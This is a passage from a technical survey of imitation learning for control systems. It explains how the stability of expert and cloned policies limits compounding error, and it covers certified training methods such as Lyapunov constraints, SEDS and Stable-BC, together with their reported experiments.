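at every step. But e is the clone's error in the states that the clone itself visits, which plain behaviour cloning, unlike DAgger, does not measure. As Zhang and colleagues observe, a clone that destabilises the system can produce disturbances that grow exponentially, and a stable expert loop does not keep its response small when the disturbances themselves explode.

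Now suppose instead that the clone's loop is stable with constants C and ρ. The same rearrangement works with the roles exchanged:

s\*(t+1) = f(s\*(t), π̂(s\*(t)) + [π\*(s\*(t)) − π̂(s\*(t))]).

The expert's run is now a disturbed run of the clone's loop, while the clone's own run has no disturbance. The deviation is again at most C·e/(1 − ρ), but e is now the clone's error in states the expert visits. Training does measure this on-expert error.

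With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01 at every step, the deviation never exceeds 2 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.2. The table gives the bound for this case and for two slower decay rates.

| ρ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Any horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 12.6 | 20 |

A bound that holds at any horizon can still be too large to use. At ρ = 0.999 the deviation may reach 2,000 times the error per step. In the lane example with g = 0.9, the formula gives exactly the ten centimetres at which the van settled.

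Training usually gives an average error rather than a limit for each step. A clone could make no mistakes for 99 steps and then one of size 1, which averages 0.01 over 100 steps but may cause a deviation of 2. The bound still limits the total. Each mistake adds at most C·(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) times its size to the summed deviation, so

Σ ‖ŝ(t) − s\*(t)‖ ≤ C/(1 − ρ) · Σ ‖π̂(s\*(t)) − π\*(s\*(t))‖.

With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, an average error of 0.01 therefore leads to an average deviation of at most 0.2. The total error and total deviation both grow with the horizon, but the deviation is always at most 20 times the error, so the error does not compound. The inequality also holds when averaged over random starting states.

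Costs can depend on actions as well as states. If the clone's policy is Lipschitz with constant L, a state deviation changes its action by at most L times as much, and the original difference between clone and expert comes on top. For a cost that changes by no more than the states and actions do, adding these contributions gives

J(π̂) − J(π\*) ≤ C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) · (summed on-expert error),

where the on-expert error is the average size of the action difference. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this form of the bound.

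### Systems that converge more slowly

Some systems pull runs together at less than an exponential rate. Tu and colleagues introduced incremental gain stability to grade them. Let D(t) be the gap between a run with inputs of size w(t) and a run without inputs. For fixed constants a, b, ζ and G of at least 1 and α above 0, the system must satisfy

Σ min{D(t), D(t)^a} ≤ ζ·D(0)^α + G·Σ max{w(t), w(t)^b}

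over every horizon, for all starting states and inputs. Gaps above 1 enter the left side at their full size. Gaps below 1 enter as D(t)^a, which is smaller, so a system with a large a may let small gaps linger.

The effect on the bound is easiest to see when both runs start in the same state and all gaps and mistakes are below 1. Let S be the summed error of the clone. The condition becomes Σ D(t)^a ≤ G·S, and Hölder's inequality, which relates sums of powers to ordinary sums, gives

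Σ D(t) ≤ T^(1−1/a) · (G·S)^(1/a).

When a = 1, a case that includes contracting systems, T disappears from the bound. As a grows, the exponent of T approaches 1. Tu and colleagues prove a similar bound that is not restricted to small gaps. As before, S refers to the expert's states if the clone's loop has the property, and to the clone's states if the expert's loop has it.

They illustrate the grading with a family of one-variable systems,

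x(t+1) = x(t) − η·x(t)·|x(t)|^p / (1 + |x(t)|^p) + η·u(t),

with p above 0 and η between 0 and 4/(5 + p). Far from zero, each step removes roughly a fixed share of x, as in a stable linear system. Near zero the pull weakens, and it weakens faster for larger p. They show that a = 1 + p and b = 1. With η = 0.3 and p = 1, an offset of 0.1 is still about 0.026 after 100 steps without further input, whereas a system that shrinks every offset by a tenth per step would reduce it to less than 0.00001.

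Slow convergence also increases the offset caused by a persistent mistake. With u fixed at 0.01, the system settles at about 0.105 for p = 1, 0.22 for p = 2 and 0.47 for p = 5. If the pull were simply η·x, it would settle at 0.01. These offsets don't keep growing with the horizon, but they are hard to reduce through better training. They scale roughly as u^(1/(1+p)), so at p = 5 halving the mistake lowers the offset by only about 11 per cent.

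Tu and colleagues tested the trend in a ten-dimensional version, with 250 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The median final distance between a plain clone and the expert rose from 0.335 at p = 1 to 2.067 at p = 5. This agrees with the theory's prediction about the expert's stability, but it does not test the bound directly because these clones had no guarantee of a stable loop.

### Value functions and recoverability

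The Q\* in the definition of recoverability is a Q-function, which gives the expected cost of taking an action and then following a given policy, in this case the expert's. If a policy's Q-function is Lipschitz in the action, a small mistake can add only a small cost. Stability of that policy's loop ensures this, because an action that is off by w moves the state by at most C·w, and the later deviations shrink geometrically. With a Lipschitz policy and the same kind of cost as before, the extra cost is at most C·(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times w.

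When the expert takes over after the mistake, this limit is a continuous counterpart of recoverability. If the expert loop is stable and no two actions differ by more than W, the recoverability constant μ is at most C·(2 + L)·W/(1 − ρ). The estimate by Ross and colleagues, 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), is the same geometric sum, 1/(1 − ρ), with ρ = e^(−δ).

Stability is more informative than recoverability because it relates the cost of a mistake to its size. If C = 2, ρ = 0.9, L = 1 and W = 1, the limit on μ is 60. A clone with continuous actions may differ from the expert at every step, giving a mismatch rate of 1. The count-based bound μTε on extra cost is then 60 per step, which is useless if no step can cost more than 1. If each difference is only 0.01, the stability bound is 0.6 per step.

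The policy that takes over also determines where the clone's mistakes must be small. A bound that uses the expert's Q-function depends on mistakes in the states the clone visits, as in DAgger's proof, while one that uses the clone's Q-function depends on mistakes in the states the expert visits. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the clone's Q-function is Lipschitz with constant Λ, the extra cost is at most Λ times the clone's summed error in the expert's states.

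Simchowitz and colleagues caution against deriving a horizon-free bound for plain cloning by assuming that every candidate clone has a Lipschitz Q-function, because whether this holds depends on the unknown dynamics as well as on the policy. They give two linear systems, each stable both alone and with its own expert, that both become unstable when the experts are exchanged.

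## Training only among policies proven stable

The bound that uses on-expert error holds only if the clone's own loop is stable, and a close fit to the demonstrations does not ensure this. One remedy is to make stability a condition of training:

minimise the imitation loss over policies π, subject to a proof that the loop under π is stable.

Engineers call a proof of stability a certificate. It usually consists of a Lyapunov function and a check that the function decreases under a model of the dynamics. Certification is a hard constraint, so the learner rejects any policy without a certificate, however well the policy fits the data.

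### One gain to learn

A simple example is the one-state system x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) with the policy u = −k·x, where k is the only adjustable number. Without control, an offset grows by 20 per cent at each step. The policy changes the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.2 − k, so the loop is stable when |1.2 − k| is below 1. The expert uses k = 0.3, which gives a factor of 0.9.

If the best fit to a few noisy demonstrations is k = 0.15, each step multiplies the offset by 1.2 − k = 1.05, and an offset of 1 grows to about 131 in 100 steps. If the learner may choose only policies with |1.2 − k| ≤ 0.95, k must lie between 0.25 and 2.15. The squared error rises as k moves away from 0.15, so the learner returns the nearest permitted value, 0.25. Each step then multiplies the offset by 0.95, and an offset of 1 shrinks to 0.006 in 100 steps. The Lyapunov function V(x) = x² certifies this stability because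 it falls by almost 10 per cent at every step.

The constrained fit has a higher training error than the unconstrained one, but it is closer to the expert's policy. The demonstrations were too noisy to show that the expert's closed loop is stable, and the constraint added that information.

But the proof depends on the coefficient being 1.2. If the true value is 1.3, the clone with k = 0.25 has a factor of 1.05 and the offset grows, despite the certificate. A stricter constraint could require stability for every coefficient up to 1.3, but the clone would then need k above 0.3, which rules out the expert's own policy. Protection against a wrong model can therefore make the imitation less accurate.

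### Linear policies and matrix inequalities

With several states and actions, the model becomes x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), where A and B are matrices. A linear policy is u = K·x, so each step multiplies the state by A + BK. The loop is stable when every eigenvalue of this matrix has a magnitude below 1.

The set of stabilising K is awkward to search because the average of two stabilising policies may not be stabilising. Suppose the next state equals the action. One policy sets the new x₁ to four times the old x₂ and the new x₂ to zero, while the other sets the new x₂ to four times the old x₁ and the new x₁ to zero. Each policy brings every state to zero within two steps. Their average sets each variable to twice the other's old value, so a state with x₁ = x₂ doubles at every step.

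A Lyapunov function gives a way round this. The loop is stable exactly when there is a positive definite matrix P (one for which xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero x) such that

P − (A + BK)ᵀ·P·(A + BK) ≻ 0,

where ≻ 0 means positive definite. This Lyapunov inequality states that V(x) = xᵀPx decreases at every step. It contains products of the two unknowns, P and K, but a change of variables removes them. With Z = P⁻¹ and Y = KZ, the inequality is equivalent to

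[ Z, AZ + BY ; (AZ + BY)ᵀ, Z ] ≻ 0,

a matrix built from four blocks, with the semicolon separating the two rows. This is a linear matrix inequality, since Z and Y appear only in sums and in products with known matrices. Its solutions form a convex set, which standard software can search efficiently, and K = YZ⁻¹ recovers the policy. For a single state with B = 1, the condition reduces to |A + K| < 1, as in the scalar example with K = −k.

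The inequality alone does not guarantee a particular decay rate. Replacing Z with r·Z in the two diagonal blocks, for some r below 1, ensures that √V falls to at most r times its previous value at each step. Stability and incremental stability are equivalent in linear systems, so the earlier bound on execution error then applies with ρ = r.

*On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (Havens and Hu, 2021) uses this inequality to constrain behaviour cloning. One of its algorithms takes a gradient step on the imitation loss, then moves Z and Y to the nearest pair that satisfies the inequality. The other alternates between improving K and improving the certificate, with a growing penalty on any disagreement between them. Both algorithms need A and B, and Havens and Hu assume that the expert is linear, apart from noise.

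The experiments tested the algorithms on random four-state systems, using at most 50 noisy demonstration pairs. When the expert's closed loop was nearly unstable, the unconstrained fit was often unstable, while the constrained fits were stable in every trial. The unconstrained fit failed less often when the expert was optimal for a quadratic cost, since such experts have a margin of stability. For these experts, a narrower constraint that admits only policies optimal for some quadratic cost worked best. That constraint biased the fit for the nearly unstable experts, because they were not optimal for any quadratic cost.

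Havens and Hu also offer a constraint for uncertain models. It limits the H∞ norm, which is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance, measured by the total energy of the signals. By the small gain theorem, a loop with a norm below γ stays stable under any model error that amplifies signals by at most 1/γ. In the scalar example, the norm from disturbance to state is 1/(1 − |1.2 − k|), which equals 20 at k = 0.25. This guarantees stability only for errors of less than 0.05 in the coefficient, so it does not cover the error of 0.1. The designer has to choose γ, and if the expert does not meet the resulting bound, the constraint will again bias the fit.

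### Neural policies with a certified region

A neural network cannot replace K in the matrix inequality because it is nonlinear. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) handles this by bounding each neuron's output. The neurons apply tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens for large inputs. If a neuron's input stays between −2 and 2, its output always lies between 0.48 and 1 times the input. The method derives such limits for all neurons from the range of states the designer allows. It then requires a single quadratic Lyapunov function to decrease for every combination of neuron outputs within the limits. The real network produces one of these combinations, so the function decreases for it too. A further change of variables turns the requirement into a linear matrix inequality.

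The guarantee is local and applies to runs that start in the ellipsoid of states with xᵀPx ≤ 1, which lies inside the allowed range. Every such run stays in the ellipsoid and converges to the equilibrium. The training objective combines the imitation loss with a reward for a larger ellipsoid, and the designer chooses how to weight the two.

Yin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an inverted pendulum, a small model aircraft and the steering of a car. In the car test, giving five times more weight to the size of the certified region enlarged its volume by only about 10 per cent, and the clone followed the expert less closely. In the aircraft test, the clones had larger certified regions than the expert, so a constrained clone can have a stronger guarantee than the policy it copies.

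These guarantees assume a linear model with no error. In the pendulum test, the allowed angle extended to 2.5 radians (about 143 degrees) from upright. At that angle the linear model overstates the torque due to gravity by a factor of four, so the certificate is weak evidence that a real pendulum would be stable that far from upright. The training algorithm also leaves a small mismatch between the network and its certificate, so the finished network needs a separate check. This check is comparatively easy because the search for P is convex again once the weights are fixed.

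### Motions that always reach their target

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011), in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, avoided the need for a model of the robot by changing what the policy controls. Their method, SEDS (Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems), learns a desired velocity for each position x of a robot's hand. A separate low-level controller converts this velocity into motor commands. The learned function has the form

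velocity = Σ hᵢ(x)·(Aᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where the weights hᵢ(x) are positive, add up to 1 and vary with position. Training fits the function to demonstrated motions under two constraints. Each term must be zero at the target x\*, and each Aᵢ + Aᵢᵀ must be negative definite.

The proof that every motion reaches the target is short. Let V be half the squared distance to the target. Since each term vanishes at x\*, it equals Aᵢ·(x − x\*), and V changes at the rate

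Σ hᵢ(x)·(x − x\*)ᵀ·Aᵢ·(x − x\*).

The second constraint makes every term of this sum negative away from the target, so the distance falls throughout the motion whatever the weights are. It would not be enough for each Aᵢ to be stable by itself. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard give the matrices

A₁ = [−1, −10; 1, −1] and A₂ = [−1, 1; −10, −1],

which both produce spirals into the target. Their equal mixture has an eigenvalue of 3.5, and almost every motion under it runs away.

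In a two-dimensional test, three standard regression methods learned motions that could stop at false targets or miss the true one, while the motions learned with SEDS reached the true target from every starting point. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard also used SEDS to fit 20 handwriting motions and to teach tasks to two robot arms. One arm learned from six demonstrations to put small blocks into a container, and it adjusted its path at once when the container moved after 1.5 seconds.

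SEDS guarantees that the arm reaches the target, but not that it closely follows the expert's path. Before it was given more examples, an arm that started to the left of the container, far from the demonstrations, went round and approached from the right. The choice of V also excludes some motions, such as first backing away from the target, because it requires the hand's distance to the target to fall throughout. On a physical robot, the guarantee also depends on a low-level controller that keeps its response bounded.

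### Stability-constrained cloning

SEDS makes runs converge to a target, whereas the bounds on execution error need incremental stability. Tu and colleagues therefore constrained the clone's loop to be incrementally gain stable. Their version of behaviour cloning solves the problem

minimise the average over demonstrations of Σ ‖π(s\*(t)) − π\*(s\*(t))‖,
subject to π having a loop with the same stability constants as the expert's.

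They assume that the dynamics and these constants are known and that the learner can represent the expert. The learner can then fit the demonstrations perfectly, and their analysis requires that it does.

Without the constraint, a clone can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still be unstable. Suppose two state variables double at each step unless the policy acts on them, and the expert returns both to zero in one step. Each run starts with an offset of 1 in one variable, which is the first with probability 1 − 1/m and the second with probability 1/m. The chance that none of m demonstrations starts with an offset in the second variable is about 37 per cent. In that case, a clone that corrects the first variable and ignores the second fits the data perfectly. Its policy matrix is also the smallest that does so, and many training methods favour small weights.

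When this clone starts with an offset in the second variable, the offset doubles at every step. The difference from the expert's action is 2·2^t at step t, and its expected sum over a run is

2·(2^T − 1)/m.

With 1,000 demonstrations and a horizon of 30, this exceeds two million. The stability constraint would exclude such a clone. A permitted clone might still handle the second variable badly, for instance by shrinking it by only 10 per cent a step, but its expected error would then be at most 9/m at any horizon. Tu and colleagues note that further assumptions or other changes to the algorithm could also rule out exponential growth.

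How many demonstrations the constrained learner needs depends on the exponent a, which is 1 for contracting systems and larger for those that converge more slowly. The estimate combines two steps. For a policy with q parameters, the clone's summed error S on new expert runs is of order T^(1−1/a)·√(q/m). Stability then turns S into an execution error of order T^(1−1/a)·S^(1/a). Setting the result equal to a tolerance ε and solving for m gives

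m ≈ q·T^(2a(1−1/a²)) / ε^(2a),

leaving out constants. Here ε refers to the summed difference between the clone's and the expert's actions in the states that the clone visits.

| Exponent a | Sufficient demonstrations | If the horizon doubles | If ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q/ε² | no change | × 4 |
| 1.5 | q·T^1.67/ε³ | × 3.2 | × 8 |
| 2 | q·T³/ε⁴ | × 8 | × 16 |
| 3 | q·T^5.33/ε⁶ | × 40 | × 64 |

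The data requirement grows more slowly than the horizon only when a is below about 1.28. This requirement is an upper bound, so a real task may need far less.

### Stable policies for collecting data

Tu and colleagues also designed CMILe (Constrained Mixing Iterative Learning), an algorithm related to DAgger. In DAgger, an unstable clone could damage a machine while collecting data, so CMILe starts with the expert in control and gradually shifts control to the clone.

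1. The current policy runs from new starting states, and the expert labels the states it reaches.
2. The learner fits a new policy to these labels while keeping it close to the current policy.
3. The next policy takes a weighted average of the two policies' actions, and this average must itself have a stable loop.
4. After the last round, the algorithm subtracts the expert's remaining share, so that the finished policy can run without the expert.

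In the main experiment, each new policy had a weight of 0.15 over 25 rounds, which left the expert with a share of less than 2 per cent. CMILe has a weaker guarantee than constrained cloning, since at a = 2 the sufficient number of demonstrations grows as T^7.5 instead of T³. The experiments suggest that CMILe often does better than cloning, which the theory does not yet explain.

### Experiments with an approximate constraint

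The main experiment used the tunable ten-dimensional system, in which a larger p means slower convergence under the expert's control. None of its neural policies had a stability certificate. Some versions omitted the stability constraint, and others added a penalty to the loss for violating it. To keep successive policies close, Tu and colleagues started each round of training from the previous weights and used a small learning rate. The table compares the plain clone's median final distance from the expert with those of the other methods.

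| Method | p = 1 | p = 3 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.335 | 1.128 | 2.067 |
| Cloning with stability penalty | 0.149 | 0.829 | 1.899 |
| CMILe | 0.199 | 1.099 | 1.535 |
| CMILe with stability penalty | 0.167 | 0.852 | 1.236 |
| DAgger | 0.318 | 0.764 | 0.948 |
| DAgger with stability penalty | 0.195 | 0.654 | 0.992 |

The penalty reduced the final distance in most cases. It more than halved the distance for cloning at p = 1, but the gain at p = 5 was small compared with the variation between trials. The benefit also depends on the measure, since cloning's average action error at p = 1 was about the same with the penalty (13.8) as without it (13.2). The results support encouraging stability during training, but they do not test the hard constraint in the theorems.

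In a smaller experiment, Tu and colleagues used an actual Lyapunov function, which they derived from the expert's solution to a linear control problem with ten states. The constraint made a visible difference to CMILe only when the expert was nearly unstable and data were scarce. They concluded that good policies tend to be stable without an explicit constraint, so they left it out of the larger experiments. The conclusion is less convincing for plain cloning. The dynamics in this test were strongly unstable without control, and even with 200 demonstrations the clone's median distance from the target was 504 after a run of only 25 steps.

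The last experiment simulated the Laikago, a four-legged robot, walking sideways for 1,000 steps while random forces pushed it. The learner imitated only the controller for the legs on the ground. All the learned policies fell more often at higher walking speeds. More demonstrations reduced the plain clone's action error at 0.2 metres per second but not at 0.3 or 0.4. A version of CMILe that kept the data from all rounds never fell at the two lower speeds.

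Tu and colleagues attribute the trend to the expert's loop, which they expect to be less stable at higher speeds. The result fits the theory, although speed is an indirect measure of stability and faster walking may be harder to imitate for other reasons. The clone also had less information than the expert because its inputs left out the robot's velocity. This experiment omitted the stability constraint too.

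### What certificates cost

A certificate usually requires a model of the dynamics, and a designer who has a good model could often build a controller without imitation. Cloning is still useful when the goal is hard to write down, as Havens and Hu argue for comfortable driving. A clone can also replace an expert that is too slow. In the car test by Yin and colleagues, the original planning controller took 0.38 seconds for 500 steps, and the clone took about 0.01 seconds.

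Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest hardware test among the certified methods of 2025 and 2026, in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*. Their expert plans several steps ahead, applies the first steering action and then plans again. They score the clone's actions with the expert's Q-function over this planning horizon, so two steering errors of the same size can count differently, for example if one occurs near a sharp bend.

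Vu and colleagues certify stability similarly to Yin and colleagues, using limits on each neuron and a quadratic Lyapunov function. A barrier term in the loss rises steeply as the policy approaches the edge of the certified set, and a projection step keeps updates inside it. During DAgger, only certified policies may control the vehicle. They ran the trained policy on a physical vehicle, but the proof applies to a linear model that is valid for small tyre slip angles.

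Certificates are also conservative, because a policy may be stable even when no certificate can be found. A stable loop may have no quadratic Lyapunov function, and the limits on the neurons allow many functions that the network never computes. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes a more flexible method, outside imitation learning, in which a second neural network serves as the Lyapunov function. An exact verifier either confirms that the function decreases or returns a state where it does not, and training uses that state to improve both networks. The paper's tests included a pendulum and quadrotors.

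Computing time limits the size of the policy. The solver used by Yin and colleagues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. Their car policy, with two layers of ten neurons, involves roughly 500 unknowns. A policy with two layers of 1,000 neurons would involve about four million unknowns, and the solver would take about 500 billion times as long.

Weaker guarantees can be easier to obtain. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, alternate imitation steps with steps that move the policy's actions towards a safe set. In a nonlinear racing task, this cut the share of runs that broke a constraint from 15 to 1 per cent without slowing laps. However, the theory covers only constraints in the training states and does not prove that the loop is stable. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) derives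 a statistical certificate from test runs that bounds, with high confidence, the probability that a policy's extra cost over a fixed horizon exceeds a given threshold. The certificate allows occasional failures and applies to new runs drawn under the same conditions as the test runs.

Stability is also harder to certify when observations are high-dimensional. A certificate for ALVINN would need a model of how 960 pixels change as the van moves, and a proof that holds for every relevant view of the road. Vu and colleagues avoid this by using a separate lane-detection system, which reduces the scene to a few quantities such as the vehicle's distance and angle from its path. The certificate then covers the dynamics of those quantities, but not errors in detecting the lane.

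## Adding stability terms to the training loss

A designer who cannot certify that a policy is stable can still favour stable policies by adding a penalty for instability to the training loss. Unlike a certified constraint, the penalty only raises the loss of unstable policies, so training may produce a somewhat unstable policy if it fits the data more closely.

In the earlier example, the system is x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) and the policy is u = −k·x. The best fit to noisy data is k = 0.15, which makes offsets grow by 5 per cent a step. Suppose the imitation loss is (k − 0.15)², and the designer adds a penalty of λ times the amount by which the growth factor exceeds 0.95. If λ is 0.2 or more, training returns k = 0.25, the same as under the hard constraint. If λ is 0.05, it returns k = 0.175, and offsets still grow by 2.5 per cent a step. The designer usually does not know in advance how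 large λ must be. However, penalties work with ordinary gradient descent and with much larger networks than the certified methods can handle.

### Matching the expert's slope

In *TaSIL* (Taylor Series Imitation Learning), Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained clones to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the state. In the lane example, matching the expert's action at d = 0 did not determine k, the clone's response to an offset. Suppose the expert would respond to an offset with u = −0.1·d. The slopes of the two policies are then −k and −0.1, so a loss that also compares slopes at d = 0 is lowest only when k = 0.1, even though the van never leaves the centre in the data.

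For one demonstration, the loss with first derivatives is the average of two numbers,

max over t of ‖π(s\*(t)) − π\*(s\*(t))‖ and max over t of ‖∂π(s\*(t)) − ∂π\*(s\*(t))‖,

where ∂π is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the state. Higher-order versions add second derivatives and so on.

This loss addresses a weakness in the bound that assumes a stable expert loop, which depends on the clone's error in the states the clone itself visits. Let κ = C/(1 − ρ), so that action differences of at most e cause a deviation of at most κ·e. Suppose the clone has so far stayed within a distance R of the expert's run. By Taylor's theorem, its action error at its own state is at most

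e + s·R + L·R²,

where e and s are the largest errors in value and slope along the expert's run, and L limits the curvature of both policies. If this sum is at most R/κ, the next deviation is also at most R, and the argument repeats at every later step. Pfrommer and colleagues derive explicit conditions: if s is at most 1/(4κ) and e is at most 1/(16κ²L), the deviation never exceeds 8κ·e.

In the lane example κ is 10, so the condition allows a slope error of at most 0.025. The loop would remain stable up to a slope error of 0.1, so the condition is stricter than necessary. But it uses only quantities measured along the expert's runs and doesn't require proving that the clone's loop is stable.

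### How many derivatives, and how much data

Matching first derivatives is not always enough. If mistakes of size e make the expert's loop deviate by at most about e^ν for small e, the clone's mistakes must stay below about R^(1/ν) to keep the deviation below R. Matching derivatives up to order j leaves an error of order R^(j+1), which is small enough for small R when j + 1 is greater than 1/ν.

Pfrommer and colleagues found that a number of demonstrations growing as (1/ε)^(1/ν), up to constants and logarithmic factors, is enough to keep the deviation to at most ε.

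| Exponent ν | Deviation from mistakes of 0.01 | Derivatives to match | Demonstrations if ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | none | × 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | first | × 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.1 | first and second | × 4 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | first to third | × 8 |

Exponential incremental stability gives ν = 1, so it requires first derivatives. The slowly converging systems of Tu and colleagues, where a persistent mistake u eventually produced an offset of roughly u^(1/2) for p = 1, would require second derivatives as well. Plain cloning has a guarantee only when ν exceeds 1, meaning that small mistakes have almost no effect. This is rare in physical systems, because a small change in an action normally causes a proportional change in the next state.

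The number of demonstrations required does not depend on the horizon. The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert and fits the demonstrations perfectly, and that there are enough demonstrations to bring the errors below the theorem's thresholds. The number required grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the chance of failure, so cutting that chance from 10 to 1 per cent takes ten times as many demonstrations.

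To test the predicted thresholds, Pfrommer and colleagues built a ten-dimensional system and varied its ν from 0.05 to 3. They trained each clone on 20 runs of 100 steps to match the expert's values alone, values and first derivatives, or values and first and second derivatives. The theory covers these clones for ν above 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively, and performance began to deteriorate around those thresholds. Matching more derivatives significantly reduced both the action error and the deviation from the expert's run.

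They also cloned neural network experts for robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, using runs of 300 steps and five random seeds. They trained behaviour cloning, DAgger and DART with and without a first-derivative term in the loss. DART adds noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations. The derivative term improved performance for a given number of demonstrations in all the harder tasks. Behaviour cloning with the term nearly matched or outperformed DAgger and DART without it in every environment. In the easy Swimmer task, nearly every method came close to the expert regardless of the loss.

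The comparison counts demonstrations, but a demonstration with derivatives contains far more information. Walker2d has 17 state variables and 6 actions, so each state comes with 102 derivatives in addition to the 6 action values. Humanoid has 376 state variables and 17 actions, which gives 6,392 derivatives per state.

### Where expert derivatives come from

If the expert is a neural network, automatic differentiation supplies its derivatives. This suits copying a slow or large controller into a smaller one. Controllers that choose actions by optimisation can also provide derivatives. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) adds a planning controller's sensitivities to the dataset and a matching term to the loss. *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies* (2026) uses the feedback gains that a gradient-based trajectory optimiser computes,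 which describe how the action should respond to a deviation. The aim is to reduce compounding error and the amount of data needed. An earlier quadrotor navigation project needed about 200,000 optimised trajectories, which took 20 hours to compute on 200 processor cores.

If an expert can only be queried for actions, its derivatives can be estimated from its actions at slightly displaced states. Pfrommer and colleagues used displacements of 0.01 in random directions. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, one direction per state was enough to match the results with exact derivatives. On Humanoid and Ant, which have many more state variables, performance improved as they added directions.

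Human demonstrators cannot report derivatives, and their actions are too noisy for this procedure. If each answer has random noise of 0.01 and the two states are 0.01 apart, the estimated slope has a typical error of 1.4. Reducing that error to the 0.025 allowed in the lane example would take about 3,200 pairs of answers for one direction at one state. Recording a person as they correct larger disturbances is a more practical way to get similar information.

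### Penalising an unstable loop

Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, dispensed with expert derivatives by penalising instability in the clone's own loop. They separate the robot's state x, such as the position of a paddle, from the environment's state y, such as the position and motion of a puck. Each has its own dynamics in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x, u) for the robot and dy/dt = h(x, y, u) for the environment. Let Δx and Δy be the gaps between the current state and a demonstrated one. If both states evolve under the clone and the gaps are small,

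d(Δx)/dt = A₁·Δx + A₂·Δy,
d(Δy)/dt = A₃·Δx + A₄·Δy,

where

A₁ = ∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u·∂π/∂x and A₂ = ∂f/∂u·∂π/∂y.

A₃ and A₄ are the corresponding derivatives for the environment. The four blocks form a matrix A, and the gaps shrink to zero if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part.

In the model-based version, the designer knows both f and h. The loss at each demonstrated state is

‖u − π(x, y)‖² + λ·Σ max(0, Re σᵢ),

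where u is the expert's action and the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of A. Mehta and colleagues keep the imitation term because stability can conflict with the task: a robot may settle at an equilibrium and stop before it has finished.

A zero penalty does not guarantee incremental stability, for two reasons. First, in the lane example in continuous time, A is −k, so a clone with k = 0 has zero penalty even though its mistakes add up without limit. Second, the eigenvalue condition applies to a fixed matrix, but A changes along a run. Neither of Khansari-Zadeh and Billard's two matrices would be penalised, yet rapid switching between them acts like their average, which is unstable, so the gap grows without limit.

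### When the environment's dynamics are unknown

A robot rarely has a model of everything it touches. Without h, the designer can compute A₁ and A₂ but not A₃ and A₄. The model-free version therefore penalises the size of A₂ and any eigenvalue of A₁ with a positive real part:

‖u − π(x, y)‖² + λ₁·‖A₂‖ + λ₂·Σ max(0, Re σᵢ(A₁)).

The accompanying bound assumes that the environment's gap never exceeds some ε. As Mehta and colleagues state it, the bound grows exponentially with time even when A₁ is stable, because it replaces the shrinking effect of A₁ with a general upper limit. For A₁ = −1, A₂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it allows a robot deviation of about 2,200 after ten units of time. If the robot starts without a deviation, solving the equation directly gives a limit of 0.1 at any time.

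The deviation of the environment, Δy, is left unbounded. The assumption that it stays small fails if the robot's errors enlarge it. For example, with A₁ = −1, A₂ = 0.5, A₃ = 3 and A₄ = −1, the robot and the environment are each stable separately, but the full matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.22, so a gap doubles about every three units of time. Reducing A₂ to zero would break this feedback, but the robot would then ignore the puck.

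### Tests on the road, in the air and at the hockey table

Mehta and colleagues evaluated the model-free version of Stable-BC in a simulated intersection, where an autonomous car had to avoid a human-driven car whose dynamics it did not know. The baselines were plain behaviour cloning and CCIL, which learns a dynamics model and uses it to generate extra training examples. They tested each policy under the training conditions, with a human driver who ignored the autonomous car, and from unfamiliar starting positions. Stable-BC had a lower average cost than both baselines in all three settings, and combining it with CCIL made almost no difference.

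The second simulation used the model-based version on a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state, which had to cross a room with seven fixed obstacles while random noise disturbed its actions. Mehta and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran 100 trials per trained policy. Stable-BC reached a high success rate with fewer demonstrations than plain cloning or DART.

In the air-hockey experiment, ten people each controlled a robot arm for about two and a half minutes, which produced roughly 3,000 examples per person. Separate policies learned from 15, 60 or 120 seconds of each person's data, and each policy played ten trials. The score was the number of consecutive successful hits, up to 25. The model-free version of Stable-BC scored significantly higher than plain cloning at all three amounts of data. The two scored similarly when trained on the pooled data of all ten people, 1,200 seconds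 in total. Stable-BC also changed direction less often per hit, even with the pooled data.

The result shows that the penalty can replace some data in a physical task, but it does not show that stability is the reason. The arm's action was its velocity, so A₁ and A₂ were the derivatives of the policy with respect to the paddle and the puck. Penalising A₂ makes the policy respond less sharply to the puck, which could by itself produce smoother motion. The experiment compared plain cloning only with the full loss, so it cannot separate this effect from the effect of the eigenvalue term.

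The project page for *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2025) also compares the method with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and a reward function. In the intersection task, Stable-BC needed fewer demonstrations to match the demonstrator. With many demonstrations, offline reinforcement learning could do better, because the reward function let it improve on imperfect demonstrations.

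### A peg at the edge of a hole

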